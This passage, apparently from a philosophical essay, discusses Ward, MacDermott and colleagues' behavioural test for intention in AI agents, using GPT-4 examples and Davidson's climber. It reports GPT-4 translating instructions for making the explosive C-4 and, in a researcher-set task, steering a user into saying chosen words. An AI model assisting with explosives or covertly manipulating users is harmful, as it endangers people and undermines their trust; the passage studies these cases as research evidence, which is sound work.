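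*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would no longer have reason to prefer its action once some other action was also certain to lead to that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. Intention can therefore be tested without access to the agent's mind, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A user told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help instead. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so by this definition it had intended the user to get help.

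The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the addition may have shown the model what the text was about, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Editing an agent's plan mid-run has the same problem, because the new words can change more than the experimenter intended.

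Their formal definition covers a single decision, not an intention that lasts through an action. One demonstration goes a little further. GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana", and had the information that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". That looks like a plan guiding several steps, though it is one conversation, and the researchers had told the model to reason its way to the goal.

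The definition also can't exclude Davidson's climber. If his partner were certain to fall anyway, the thought of dropping him would not unnerve the climber, and his grip would hold. His behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed, so by the behavioural test he loosened his grip with the intention of making his partner fall. Ward and colleagues can reply that their test suits a system better the more it behaves like a rational agent, and that a climber with trembling fingers is not behaving like one. But their models begin with a decision, and the case puts in doubt whether the climber decided to loosen his grip.
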